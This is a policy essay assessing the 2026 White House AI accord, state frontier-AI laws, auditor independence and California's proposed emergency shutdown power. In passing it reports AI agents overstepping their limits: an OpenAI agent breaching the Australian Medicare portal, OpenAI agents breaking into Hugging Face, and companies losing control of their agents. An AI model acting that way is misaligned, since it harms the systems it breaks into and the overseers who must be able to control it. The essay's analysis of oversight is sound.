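On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies promised four layers of protection: monitoring of their models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to have the team and the auditor in place by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the board committees should have met by then.

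Much of this would probably have happened anyway. Many AI developers already had internal safety teams, and President Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from a similar group of companies in 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). METR had already spent weeks examining Anthropic. The Accord may matter more for companies that have had less outside scrutiny, and it brings in auditors about a year before Illinois will require them. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same ideas. If legislators dropped that bill because they thought the Accord had solved the problem, the Accord would have done more harm than good.

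The same group still decides whether to release a model. None of the four promises lets an auditor stop a model's release. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems, and it might ask for a delay, but the companies haven't promised to wait for its approval.

The auditors' independence is also doubtful. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define a qualified auditor or independence, and has no rules on conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of the audit. Desai is right about the gap, though she runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour experienced auditors. The government won't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, and the companies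 will develop the standards themselves. At Meta and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, the board committee has a further weakness because Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk can replace its members.

The Accord has moved little power to the government, but it may give the six companies more power over smaller ones if customers and regulators come to expect the standards the six agree on. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

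*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers have also complained about a separate federal framework for reviewing frontier models, which officials kept private after meeting the leading companies in August. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. As long as only officials and a few companies know the rules, nobody else can tell whether the two groups are checking each other or sharing power.

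The Accord does worst on the last question. It creates no legal duties, and Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company in an emergency, or one that had just gained a large lead, could abandon it just when an honest audit would hurt the company most. The signatories left open a remedy, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

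So far the Accord promises to spread knowledge about frontier AI, but not control over it. This could still prevent some harm, since a company's own directors can't act on a danger they haven't heard about. The Accord's value depends on whether the auditors can examine unreleased models and their training data, whether the public will see the findings, and what happens when a company disputes one. None of this was known in early December.

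### The California, New York and Illinois laws

The states have gone further than the White House because their measures are laws, which companies can't withdraw from. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

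| Law | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and may not punish whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors register with the state and meet independence rules, but developers don't have to hire one | Registry due by December 2027, compulsory from January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
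| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers undergo an independent audit every year | Law from January 2027, audits from 2028 |

It is too early to say how much difference these laws have made, but one sign is discouraging. SB 53 was in force when an OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, but Australia's government didn't hear about the breach until September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) then directed officials to consider widening the definition of a critical incident to cover recent cases in which companies lost control of their agents. This suggests the existing definition didn't clearly cover them.

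None of the duties in the table lets an outsider block a release, but they do let more people find out about dangers, including some from models that a company never sells. SB 53 requires developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the California Legislature exempted these assessments and the incident reports from the public records law, so a few officials may learn about a danger that voters don't know about. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every ten minutes at its mid-2026 rate.

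California has done the most to make auditors independent. Under AB 1405, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could bias them. An employee who was responsible for the subject of an audit at the company within the past 12 months can't work on that audit. The audits are voluntary, but a company that harms someone can cite one in court as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. Illinois requires audits. The two states' laws would work well together if Illinois required auditors to meet California's rules, but it isn't clear that it will.

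Rules about payment don't remove every kind of dependence. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI could have refused that access. The model METR used also came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so it might have missed faults the two shared. Neither problem shows that METR's findings were wrong, but a group that needs a company's goodwill for its next investigation has a reason to soften its criticism in this one. Rif Saurous of METR told California's Senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

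In November, experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended much stronger measures. State officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting them choose their own. The state would set safety standards for every stage of training and deployment, and could cap the use of AI to improve AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It could also order a company to shut down a model given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards.

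A shutdown power would do better on the second question than anything in the Accord or the existing laws, because it would let someone outside the company stop a dangerous model. It also raises the fourth question most sharply. If the same state government set the standards, licensed and assigned the auditors, and ordered the shutdowns, the auditors might come to depend on officials instead of the companies. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and any governor with such a power could threaten companies for political reasons. Court review and the duty to lift the order are good protections against this. It would be better still if the body that licensed auditors could not also order shutdowns.

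Even a well-designed shutdown power couldn't reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. It might also conflict with Trump's memorandum if American forces depended on the model, and nobody has tested whether a state's order would prevail. The recommendations aren't binding, and legislators can't propose bills based on them until December 7.

State laws may be weakened before they pass. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Having laws in three states gives some protection against one governor or legislature changing course, but Congress could still override all of them.
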